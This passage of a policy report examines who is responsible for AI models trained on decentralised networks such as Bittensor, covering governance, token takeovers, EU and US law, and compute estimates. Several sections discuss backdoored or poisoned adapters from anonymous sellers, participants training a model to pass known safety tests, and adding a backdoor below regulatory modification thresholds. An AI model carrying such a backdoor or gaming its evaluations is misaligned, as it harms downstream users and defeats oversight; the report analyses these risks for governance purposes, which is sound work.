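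Supporters of this view have in mind mechanisms like those in two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 would create public registers of AI agents, their reputations and the checks they have passed. Other agents could not discover unregistered agents. ERC-8183 would hold the payment for a job until an evaluator confirmed the work. Neither draft is widely used, and both concern agents trading services, but a training network could adopt the same mechanisms.

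One such rule would withhold each participant's tokens until independent evaluators had tested the updated model for safety and signed a passing result. The software can enforce a score, but people must choose the tests, the pass mark and the evaluators. A participant who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them. Bittensor does not base payment on safety tests. According to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), the network's notes on its July release, each subnet's share of new tokens depends on the average market price of that subnet's own token, with a penalty if tokens meant for participants are destroyed. Within Covenant's subnet, the validator mainly rewarded updates that improved the model's predictions. Another July upgrade introduced collateral for registering participants, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*. A safety rule could use such a deposit, but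 the network has no safety test to attach it to.

A protocol could also refuse any update that arrives without a signed data list. The participant would list every training file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the list with a private key. Investigators who later found poisoned text could see which accounts had declared it. They would learn nothing about files that a participant used but didn't list, because a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. Bittensor's software can sign messages between participants, as Arbos describes, so that the recipient knows which key sent exactly which data, but the network doesn't require anyone to declare what they trained on.

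Finally, the protocol could keep a finished model private for perhaps 30 days while outsiders test it, and give some group the power to block its release. This delay only makes sense if participants don't already have the model. In Covenant-72B they all did, so a delay would have kept the model from everyone except the people who trained it. Bittensor is planning a delay for changes to its own software but has no such rule for model releases.

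Bittensor has therefore adopted none of these as a network-wide safety rule. The closest working example among the systems described so far is Pluralis' Authorizer, which can reject machines running altered software. Hu and Rong want this kind of automatic barrier, but the Authorizer is run by a company and checks the participant's program rather than the safety of the model.

Hu and Rong recognise that such rules give great power to whoever writes them, and set four conditions for using that power. The first is legitimacy, which requires a recognised authority behind the rules, as building codes have from the law. The second is that people must be able to contest the rules and get them changed, which is difficult if the designers have made the code permanent. The third is transparency, which requires a readable account of the values and compromises in the rules, because publishing the code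 is not enough. The fourth is non-domination, which forbids any group from using its control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over everyone else.

They also warn that participants can escape a strict protocol by moving to a more permissive one. They think regulators could manage this problem because relatively few people design the underlying networks and hardware, and those people are easier to find than anonymous users. The remedy therefore still depends on having someone to regulate, though it would be the designers rather than the participants.

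### Votes and who can buy them

Token holders are the obvious candidates to approve the rules because they own a stake in the network. Participants in Long's design also own a stake, in the form of shares that they must be able to transfer for customers to get access. If those shares carry votes, anyone who buys the shares also gets the votes.

Bittensor shows how this works in practice. Fortune (2025) reports that Steeves, a former Google engineer, modelled it on Bitcoin mining. Its main token is TAO, and each subnet has its own token. After Covenant left, Steeves announced that Bittensor would base subnet ownership on locked tokens, The Block reported. The July release made this change. Holders who lock a subnet's tokens build up a score called conviction, which grows with the number of tokens and how long they are locked. Once a subnet is more than a year old, control can pass to the account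 with the highest score.

The rule at first required the combined conviction of all holders to exceed 10 per cent of the subnet's tokens. In August Bittensor changed it to require a single account to reach 18 per cent, which its release notes describe as raising the "TAO cost of a takeover". At the rates published in July, a buyer who permanently locked a quarter of the eligible tokens would pass 18 per cent in about 55 days. The existing owner could resist by locking more tokens, which would count in full immediately. One subnet owner told TAO Daily that taking over a low-value subnet might be cheaper than buying a new place on the network. If a subnet's safety test were part of its own rules, a buyer who gained control could try to remove it.

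A token holder can put pressure on a subnet without winning a vote. The Block reported that Steeves, responding to Covenant's accusations on X, wrote that his sale of some tokens in Covenant's subnets had changed the subnets' payments just as any holder's sale would. A wealthy opponent of a safety rule could sell tokens to put the same pressure on a subnet that adopted the rule.

Writing the rule into the whole network would protect the rule from the buyer of one subnet, but its survival would then depend on who controls the network. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a system in which three Opentensor Foundation employees, known as the Triumvirate, made proposals that needed majority approval from a Senate of leading token-backed accounts. The network has since removed the Senate. "There is no on-chain voting today," according to Bittensor's *Governance*, and the foundation's three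 keys control software upgrades. Sam Dare of Covenant accused Steeves of controlling the keyholders and of changing the network "without process and without consensus". Steeves answered Dare's specific complaints but not this accusation. The documentation confirms that power is concentrated in three keys, but it doesn't settle whether Steeves directs the keyholders.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a replacement that is still under development. A selected group of up to 20 people could make proposals, each of which would need the support of two of the three Triumvirate members within seven days. An approved proposal would take effect after one to two days unless a group of at most 32 reviewers cancelled it by a vote of 51 per cent. Sixteen of the reviewers' seats would go to the accounts with the largest average stakes and 16 to the owners of the subnets with the highest token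 prices, so money would influence both halves. The averages and a warm-up period of about 30 days would prevent anyone from buying a seat overnight. As of October 2026, the network's list of upgrades did not include a launch of this system.

Of Hu and Rong's conditions, Bittensor best meets transparency, since it publishes its rules and explains them in ordinary language. Its rules are harder to contest because the holders of three keys decide, and the planned review would give no vote to people outside the network who might be harmed by a model trained on it. For now, the keyholders belong to a named foundation that a regulator can contact, but TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that the foundation plans to move its remaining powers into the protocol and then dissolve.

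## The view that the law can still find someone responsible

As long as the Opentensor Foundation exists, a regulator who objects to something on Bittensor has an organisation to contact. People who hold the third view think this is the normal situation. A model reaches the public only after somebody has organised its training, published the weights, hosted them, sold access or built them into a product, and at least one of those parties usually works under a real name. The law can place duties on that party even if the others stay anonymous.

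On this view, the law can find someone responsible for the errors of the shipping company's contract assistant without tracing the anonymous seller of the faulty adapter. Customers who lost money already know which company sent them the wrong answers.

Lawmakers have mostly acted on this view, and some think the existing rules don't take it far enough. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of firms behind an AI system and the gap left when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault in national courts.

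### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic case for the view comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that person then has a reason to do so. American judges use a related test for negligence, which dates from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

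cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that an adapter bought from a stranger has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor that would cost the shipping company's customers €2 million. The expected loss is €20,000. The seller could have avoided it at no cost by not tampering with the adapter, but the seller is known only by a blockchain address. The shipping company could buy a €5,000 test. If the test finds half of all backdoors, it prevents €10,000 of expected loss and is worth buying. Making the company pay for its customers' losses gives it a reason to buy the test.

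But the company may not know what to test for. If the test finds only one backdoor in ten, the company would spend €5,000 to prevent €2,000 of expected loss, so it would sensibly skip the test and pay damages if a backdoor caused harm. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this kind of problem by proposing to place liability on whoever is best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. A company that bought a file of numbers from a stranger is badly placed to do either.

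Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" describes a similar injustice. In a partly automated system, the nearest human operator tends to get the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Hu and Rong apply the phrase to people who own a company run by AI agents, but it fits the buyer of an anonymous adapter nearly as well.

It does not fit perfectly, because the buyer chose the supplier. A company that expects to lose €20,000 on each anonymous adapter should be willing to pay up to €20,000 more for a safe one from a seller with a name, an address and insurance. Liability can therefore push buyers away from anonymous suppliers even when no test works. This effect probably matters more than any testing that liability encourages.

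However, it depends on the buyer having enough to lose. If the shipping company's total assets are €100,000, it can't lose more than that, and its own expected loss falls to €1,000. Even a perfect test at €5,000 would then cost the company more than it could expect to save. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Liability therefore works least well where it is most needed, because small firms without much money are also the most likely to buy cheap components from strangers.

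### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the provider. This is the person, company, public authority "or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away counts as placing it on the market if done in the course of a commercial activity. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the computers, so it can apply to models trained on other people's machines.

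The European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines that July how it would apply the definition when several parties are involved. A company that has another firm build a model and then releases it is the provider. A developer who uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face remains the provider. When a consortium releases a model that different people or organisations developed for it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

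The example of the coordinator closely fits a decentralised training run, but it helps a regulator only if the coordinator is known. Hu and Rong object that the Act's exemptions for open-source models presuppose an identifiable provider and do not deal with pseudonymous developers. They are right about the text, although a pseudonymous developer is still a natural person who has released a model. The legal definition covers that person well enough, but the Commission cannot fine them without knowing who they are.

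Even when a provider can be found, the Act requires little safety work on most models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

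Releasing a model as open source removes some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or supply information to businesses that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative inside it. The copyright policy and the summary of training content are still required. The Commission justifies the exemptions on the grounds that anyone can examine an open model's published weights and design. For a model from an anonymous team, however, the representative would have been the only contact in Europe with a known address.

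A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider does not make money from access to it. The Commission counts a model as monetised if its provider offers it only on the provider's own paid platform. This would rule out Long's Protocol Learning, in which the weights stay hidden and customers pay to use the model. Such a network would have to provide the full documentation, but it is not obvious who would be in charge of writing it.

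Someone can also become a provider by modifying a model, if the Commission considers the change in its generality, capabilities or systemic risk significant. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. For ordinary models, this is a third of 10²³ arithmetical operations, where 10²³ is the amount of training at which the Commission generally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. Retraining Covenant-72B would take roughly 370 billion tokens to pass the one-third mark. Covenant's own fine-tuning used 14.8 billion, and sellers of adapters normally use far less. A seller can therefore add a backdoor while staying far below the threshold, though the Commission calls the test indicative and could depart from it.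 Modifiers who do become providers have to document only their own changes.

Teutonic exposes another weakness in the test. Its best model changed hands 203 times. If each winner added only 1 per cent to the computation already spent, the total would have grown more than sevenfold, yet no winner would have come close to adding a third. Dendrite Holdings is the sensible candidate for provider, because its name is on the model's description. If the last winner had instead posted the weights under a pseudonym, only that person would fit the Act's definition.

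Suppliers of smaller components have very few duties. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the Act requires suppliers of tools, services or components to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. A shipping company's contract assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the adapter's seller would have no duty to the company under this rule. The company would be the provider of the assistant as an AI system, with light duties such as making sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

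Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures up to withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) comes closer to supporting the third view, because it provides for cases where nobody can find the manufacturer. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Software counts as a product, whether downloaded or used over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

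Suppose a manufacturer builds an adapter from an anonymous seller into the controller of a home heating system, and a hidden fault in the adapter overheats a flat and injures the tenant. The tenant can claim the whole loss from the controller's manufacturer, wherever the fault came from. The adapter's maker is also liable if the manufacturer chose to include the adapter and it made the controller defective. Each of them owes the full amount, so the manufacturer bears the loss if the adapter's seller is never found. This shifts Dennis Thompson's problem of many hands from the victim to the manufacturer.

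If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the tenant can turn to the importer or to the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the goods is liable. If none of these can be identified within the EU, a distributor may have to pay unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace can face the same liability if it presents the product in a way that would lead an ordinary consumer to think the marketplace was the seller. This gives everyone in the chain a reason to know who supplied them. The AI Act has no equally general rule for models.

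The directive also helps claimants who lack information. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A firm that used a poisoned adapter would try it, and the outcome would depend on how well the best available methods find backdoors.

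The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects the volunteer who wrote the software but not a manufacturer who builds it into a commercial product. Liability therefore moves to the first business in the chain, as the third view recommends.

The directive does not, however, help the shipping company's customers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A business that paid the wrong party for a delay has only lost money, so it has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with some negligence claims.

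### Developers in American law

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The words about initiating training cover a coordinator who starts a run on other people's computers. The definition also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A coordinator arguably uses the power that participants contribute, but a participant who supplies 1 per cent of it plainly doesn't meet the requirement alone.

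The definitions in SB 53 don't explain what "person" means. California's unfair competition law defines the word to include associations and other organisations of persons, and a court could well read SB 53 the same way. An unincorporated network might then count as a developer, but it would probably have few obligations. The duty to publish a safety framework and SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it or share an owner with it. Strangers on an open network do none of these things, so their revenue would not be combined.

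The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used "entity" instead of "person" and left it undefined. Federal law has a general definition of "person" that includes associations, but none for "entity", so the change made it less certain that the bill covered a network, and doubtful that it covered a single individual. The main duties, including a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, fell on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A thousand independent participants who spent $1 million each would together reach the $1 billion threshold, but the bill would not have added up their spending unless somebody controlled them. The bill let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them.

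Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, went further in the same direction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply a revenue test only to large developers. Under the federal draft, a network that gave its models away might have trained the most powerful model in the world without anyone legally counting as its frontier developer.

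More ambitious bills followed in the autumn. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which had become law by 4 December. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone released an advanced model, so an anonymous coordinator could not comply without applying for it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which assumes that the developer is an organisation they can work within. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

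That liability rule is the closest American counterpart to the third view, because it would not require showing that the developer was careless. Its backers want to stop relying on the companies' assurances. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs quoted her in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as saying that companies currently "write their own rules". Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. All these proposals respond to large companies with known addresses. A network of strangers would test the proposals' definitions in ways that the recent incidents at those companies have not.

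### Token holders as partners

If a network has no company behind it, American courts can sometimes treat its members as partners in a business. Two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to, and each partner is personally liable for all the partnership's debts. Courts have begun to apply this old rule to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage a shared project through software and the votes of token holders.

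In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US derivatives regulator sued Ooki DAO, a group that ran a trading service on the Ethereum blockchain. The founders had transferred control from their company to token holders in 2021, and one of them had said this would leave nobody able to comply with regulators. The regulator treated the DAO as an unincorporated association of the people who had voted with their tokens. It delivered the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. (Hu and Rong mention that other courts have let claimants send legal papers to anonymous defendants as blockchain tokens.) A federal judge in California accepted that the DAO could be sued, but also had the regulator serve the two founders, who were known token holders.

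Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to take down its website. The judge therefore never heard a contested argument about which token holders belonged to the association. The order was also against the DAO, not any named voter. Summer Mersinger, a commissioner at the regulator, had objected from the start that making people liable for voting would discourage them from taking part in governance. Her objection is a problem for anyone who hopes token holders will vote for safety rules, because a holder who helped to adopt a safety test could become liable, while one who ignored the vote would not.

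In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued over money he lost on tokens issued by Lido, a service that pools deposits on Ethereum. He sued the DAO and four investment firms that held its tokens. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Lido and three of the firms. The judge found that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership, that people rather than self-running software made its decisions, and that the three firms took a meaningful part in running it. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm because the complaint didn't show that it had done much beyond investing. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish that anyone was a partner.

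Both disputes were about financial law, but a claim over a harmful model would be about negligence, which also has some precedent. In 2023 another federal court in California let customers of the bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki, pursue a negligence claim over a theft on the theory that holders of its governance tokens were partners.

The partnership rule applies to some AI training networks much more easily than others. A participant who receives tokens for submitting useful updates looks like a contractor, and partnership law does not presume that someone paid for services is a partner. In Long's Protocol Learning, by contrast, contributors would own shares in the model, earn money from customers and have to agree to any change, which is close to a textbook description of co-owners running a business. The design Long recommends for spreading power would therefore also spread liability. On Bittensor,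 ordinary holders of TAO currently have no vote and would be hard to portray as partners. The owner of an account that wins control of a subnet by locking up tokens would be a far better target for a lawsuit, if anyone can identify them.

Networks can avoid this exposure by registering. Since 2024, for example, Wyoming has let a DAO with at least 100 members become a type of non-profit association whose members are not personally liable for its debts. A claimant then has an organisation to sue but can no longer pursue its members, which leaves the claimant worse off if the association owns little.

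### Identity checks on rented processors

Governments could also reduce the number of anonymous suppliers. Banks have to identify their customers, and the same duty could apply to companies that rent out processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a check of the customer's identity, key staff, ultimate owners and stated purpose. A single provider could introduce such a check without new technology.

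The United States came fairly close to requiring this. An executive order in October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would verify their foreign customers, and the department published a proposal in January 2024. The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. That revocation did not cover a 2021 order that also called for such checks. Ansari treats the 2023 order as a working precedent for identity checks, but it is a weak one because no final rule ever required cloud companies to carry them out.

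Even a final rule would have been hard to apply to the two large training runs. Ansari points out that customers can divide their work among several providers or countries, and no provider sees what happens on hardware that people own themselves. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B used single consumer graphics cards, many of which may have been in their homes. Ansari also reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but this was measured on customers who were not trying to hide. Accuracy falls when the work is spread over several providers.

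Rules that apply only above a certain size would miss these runs. The 2023 order required reports about computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Covenant expected each participant to provide eight B200 processors, which together perform about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, roughly 5,000 times less than the threshold. Even combined, the participants active at an average moment would have fallen short by a factor of more than 200. Egan and Heim's proposal, which Ansari summarises, would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal limit. This would catch a customer who spreads a large job over many months, but it would miss a job divided among many customers.

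Identity checks would be more useful if they were aimed at coordinators. Somebody had to run the validator for Covenant-72B and host more than a trillion tokens of prepared text. Those tasks need reliable machines for months, and the people who rent out such machines usually want a customer they can bill. But the tasks need little computing power compared with the training, so an identity rule aimed at the largest customers would miss whoever did them.

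### Covenant-72B with and without its coordinator

The law can readily hold someone responsible for Covenant-72B as it was actually made. Covenant AI coordinated the run and released the model under its own name, so under the Commission's guidelines it is almost certainly the provider. Its remaining duties in the EU are the copyright policy and the summary of training content, because the model has an open licence and appears large enough to be general-purpose but too small for the systemic-risk category. The participants are not providers. Signing the technical report does not make its nine authors providers either, and as employees or founders they would normally be liable only for their own wrongdoing.

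The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the March 2026 release of Covenant-72B because it applies only to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It will cover a later product that contains Covenant-72B, and the main defendant will be that product's manufacturer. Covenant could also be liable for a later model released on the same terms, depending on whether that release counts as commercial. Covenant charged nothing for Covenant-72B's weights, but it is a business, and its subnets received payments in tokens.

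In California, SB 53 does not apply to a model this small. An injured person could still sue Covenant for negligence, for instance for failing to screen updates properly, or sue whichever company used the model. A participant who deliberately sabotaged the model would also be liable, if the injured person could identify them. Investigators could start with Cloudflare, where each participant had a storage account. Many participants probably also rented their processors from companies that kept billing records.

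Suppose the same participants train the same model for a coordinator known only by a pseudonym, who posts the weights from an account opened with a disposable email address. Under EU law the coordinator is still the provider, but regulators can't reach them. The Commission could try its alternative and treat the whole group as the provider, but it would then have to decide who belongs to the group and who pays the fine. The hosting site does not become the provider. A European company that builds the model into a product has duties for its own system, but it becomes the model's provider only if it retrains the model heavily.

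An exception applies if the makers of a model have clearly excluded the EU from its distribution. The Commission then treats whoever brings it into the EU within a system as the provider. A pseudonymous coordinator who adds a line to the licence forbidding European use would therefore pass the provider's duties to a company that can be found. Without that line, the duties stay with the coordinator, who ignores them. A licence with such a ban would probably not count as open-source, so the company would have to provide full technical documentation for a training run it knows nothing about.

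Under American law, the victim's most promising defendant would be the business that used the model. Next would be the owner of the subnet where the training took place, if that person directed the run and has a traceable account. Large token holders who took part in decisions come third, since they might be partners, as in the Lido case. The Opentensor Foundation comes fourth. It controls upgrades to Bittensor's software, but the victim would have to show that it owed a duty to people harmed by a model it neither designed nor released. Ordinary participants, who are paid for their updates, would be the least promising defendants.

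The business that used the model is therefore the only defendant that remains in both versions and under both legal systems. This is a strength of the third view, since most people will encounter such a model through a business's product. It doesn't help when there is no product, as when someone downloads the weights and uses them to defraud a stranger. That person is liable, but if the coordinator is anonymous, there may be nobody else the victim can sue. For harm of that kind, Hu and Rong's description of the law is accurate.

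### What a court or a new rule would have to decide

A useful test case would involve an anonymous coordinator, an injured person and a business that had built the model into a product it sold. In Europe, the tenant with the overheated flat would probably win against the maker of the heating controller without raising any new point of law. The case would be harder if the manufacturer argued that nobody could have found the backdoor. The court would then have to decide whether a firm can use this defence if it chose a component whose maker it could not identify. If the court decided that it cannot, every manufacturer selling in Europe would have a strong reason to demand names from its suppliers.

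The Court of Justice would have to rule on whether the words "other body" in the AI Act include a network with no legal form and, if so, which of its members must do the compliance work and pay the fine. In the United States, an appeals court would have to rule on what makes a token holder or a paid contributor a partner, and do so after a full trial rather than on a default or an early motion. A decision that voting is enough would expose many people with little influence to liability, while one that required actual control would leave only a handful of defendants, those best able to prevent the harm.

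Legislators could settle more of this than any court by extending the Commission's exception, so that whoever first offers a model commercially takes on the provider's duties if no provider can be identified. The Product Liability Directive already treats distributors who can't name their suppliers in a similar way. Small companies that rely on open models would reasonably object that they have neither the training records nor the money to do a developer's work. Most would stop using models from unnamed sources, and that would be a large part of the rule's effect.

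## How capable a model this kind of training can produce

A rule that discourages businesses from using anonymous suppliers is justified only if those suppliers can provide a dangerous model. So far, networks of strangers have trained models roughly as good as those that large companies released in 2023. But an anonymous supplier can offer a far more capable model by fine-tuning a large company's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

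### Covenant-72B against its peers

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B, before its chat fine-tuning, with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. One was LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and the other was K2, from the open research project LLM360. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
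| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| OpenBookQA (applying basic science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

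Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, after training on less text than either. It also did much better than earlier models trained over the internet. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, scored 24.2, about what guessing would achieve. Both runs admitted only vetted participants.

Covenant-72B gained its lead on MMLU in the last stage of training. Just before the final 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, it scored 62.5, about three points below both rivals. Over a quarter of that final text was instruction data, which may help with exam questions. Lidin and colleagues caution that the three models also differ in their data and training recipes. The comparison is good evidence that training on strangers' computers can produce a capable model, but it can't show how much better the model would have been if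 trained on the same text in a single data centre.

The chat version's results were more uneven. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 26.3, against 19.1 for K2's chat version and 10.7 for LLaMA-2-70B's. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 63.9, against K2's 79.0. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 39.7, slightly below a LLaMA-2 model with only 7 billion weights. Covenant's team had left examples of extended reasoning out of the fine-tuning data and trained the model on passages of at most about 8,000 tokens. Both choices make it poorly suited to long, complicated tasks.

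These tests are of little use for comparing Covenant-72B with the models of late 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both reached 166 on this index, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored higher.

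According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the index, roughly level with a model of 1.5 billion weights from the same period. Its deficit of 68 points is very large, since the best open-weight models are normally about 8 points behind the best closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Covenant-72B would do better than INTELLECT-1 because it used about eight times as much computation, but Lidin and colleagues don't give it a score on the index or report any tests for dangerous abilities.

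### Counting the operations

Regulators often use the amount of computation that went into a model as a rough guide to its abilities. When a token passes forward through a model, each weight takes part in about two arithmetical operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as many again, which gives the usual estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

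For Covenant-72B this is 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. For Pluralis-8B it is 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or about 2.6 × 10²². (Avraham and colleagues measured slightly more, 3.1 × 10²², because the formula is only an approximation.)

Marin, an open project with known organisers that trains on donated processors, is a useful comparison. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this run the largest ever conducted in the open. The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so training on the planned 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

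| Run | Operations | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | about a quarter | 1/390 | 1/3,900 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8 times | 1/21 | 1/210 |
| Marin (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 times | 1/4 | 1/40 |

The Commission's threshold for general-purpose models is 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53's threshold for frontier developers is 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B exceeds only the first of these thresholds. A network of strangers would need a training run about 21 times as large to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

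The calculation is less reliable for open networks than for companies. It leaves out the computation spent on updates that validators reject, and they rejected nearly a third of the updates submitted for Covenant-72B. It also needs a token count, which is hard to establish in a competition like Teutonic because each participant decides how long to train. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that clusters too small to require registration could in principle be combined to train on a regulated scale.

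Fixed thresholds also become less useful as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match what 10²⁵ operations achieve today if it were started a little under three years from now. At the fastest rate, the wait would be about nine months. Both forecasts assume that the organisers know the improved methods, which companies may keep to themselves.

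### The cost of slow connections

Processors do less useful work when they cooperate over the internet. To measure the loss, Avraham and colleagues divided the tokens Pluralis-8B processed each second by the combined rated speed of every processor in the run. The result was 63 per cent of the figure for a similar Llama model on a cluster of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A run like this would therefore need about 1.6 times the cluster's rated speed to process tokens as quickly. That loss is modest for a run that relied on consumer graphics cards, but the run was small, with a combined rated speed equal to about 40 H100s.

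The 63 per cent figure measures how fast the system processed text, not how much the model learned from it. Avraham and colleagues therefore compared the training loss with that of a reference run in a data centre, which had a slightly lower loss. The reference run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps and used the same compressed design, so the comparison does not measure any harm from the compression itself. Pluralis had planned the step sizes for a run of 154,900 steps but stopped well short of that, and more training would probably have improved the model.

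When participants each train their own copy of the model for a while before averaging, as in Covenant-72B, adding participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result. Nobody has tested this with anywhere near that many participants.

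### Whether networks can catch up

Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to prevent much larger runs. Training a model with 671 billion weights over home connections would take about 5,000 years if participants exchanged complete gradients after every step, but methods like Covenant's avoid this. The bigger difficulty is finding enough processors. In December 2025, Covenant AI's network was the largest that Epoch AI could find, and it was about 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre.

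However, the networks' largest training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the largest company runs were growing about 5-fold a year. The company runs were still about 1,000 times larger, but the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculated that it would close in five and a half years if both trends continued.

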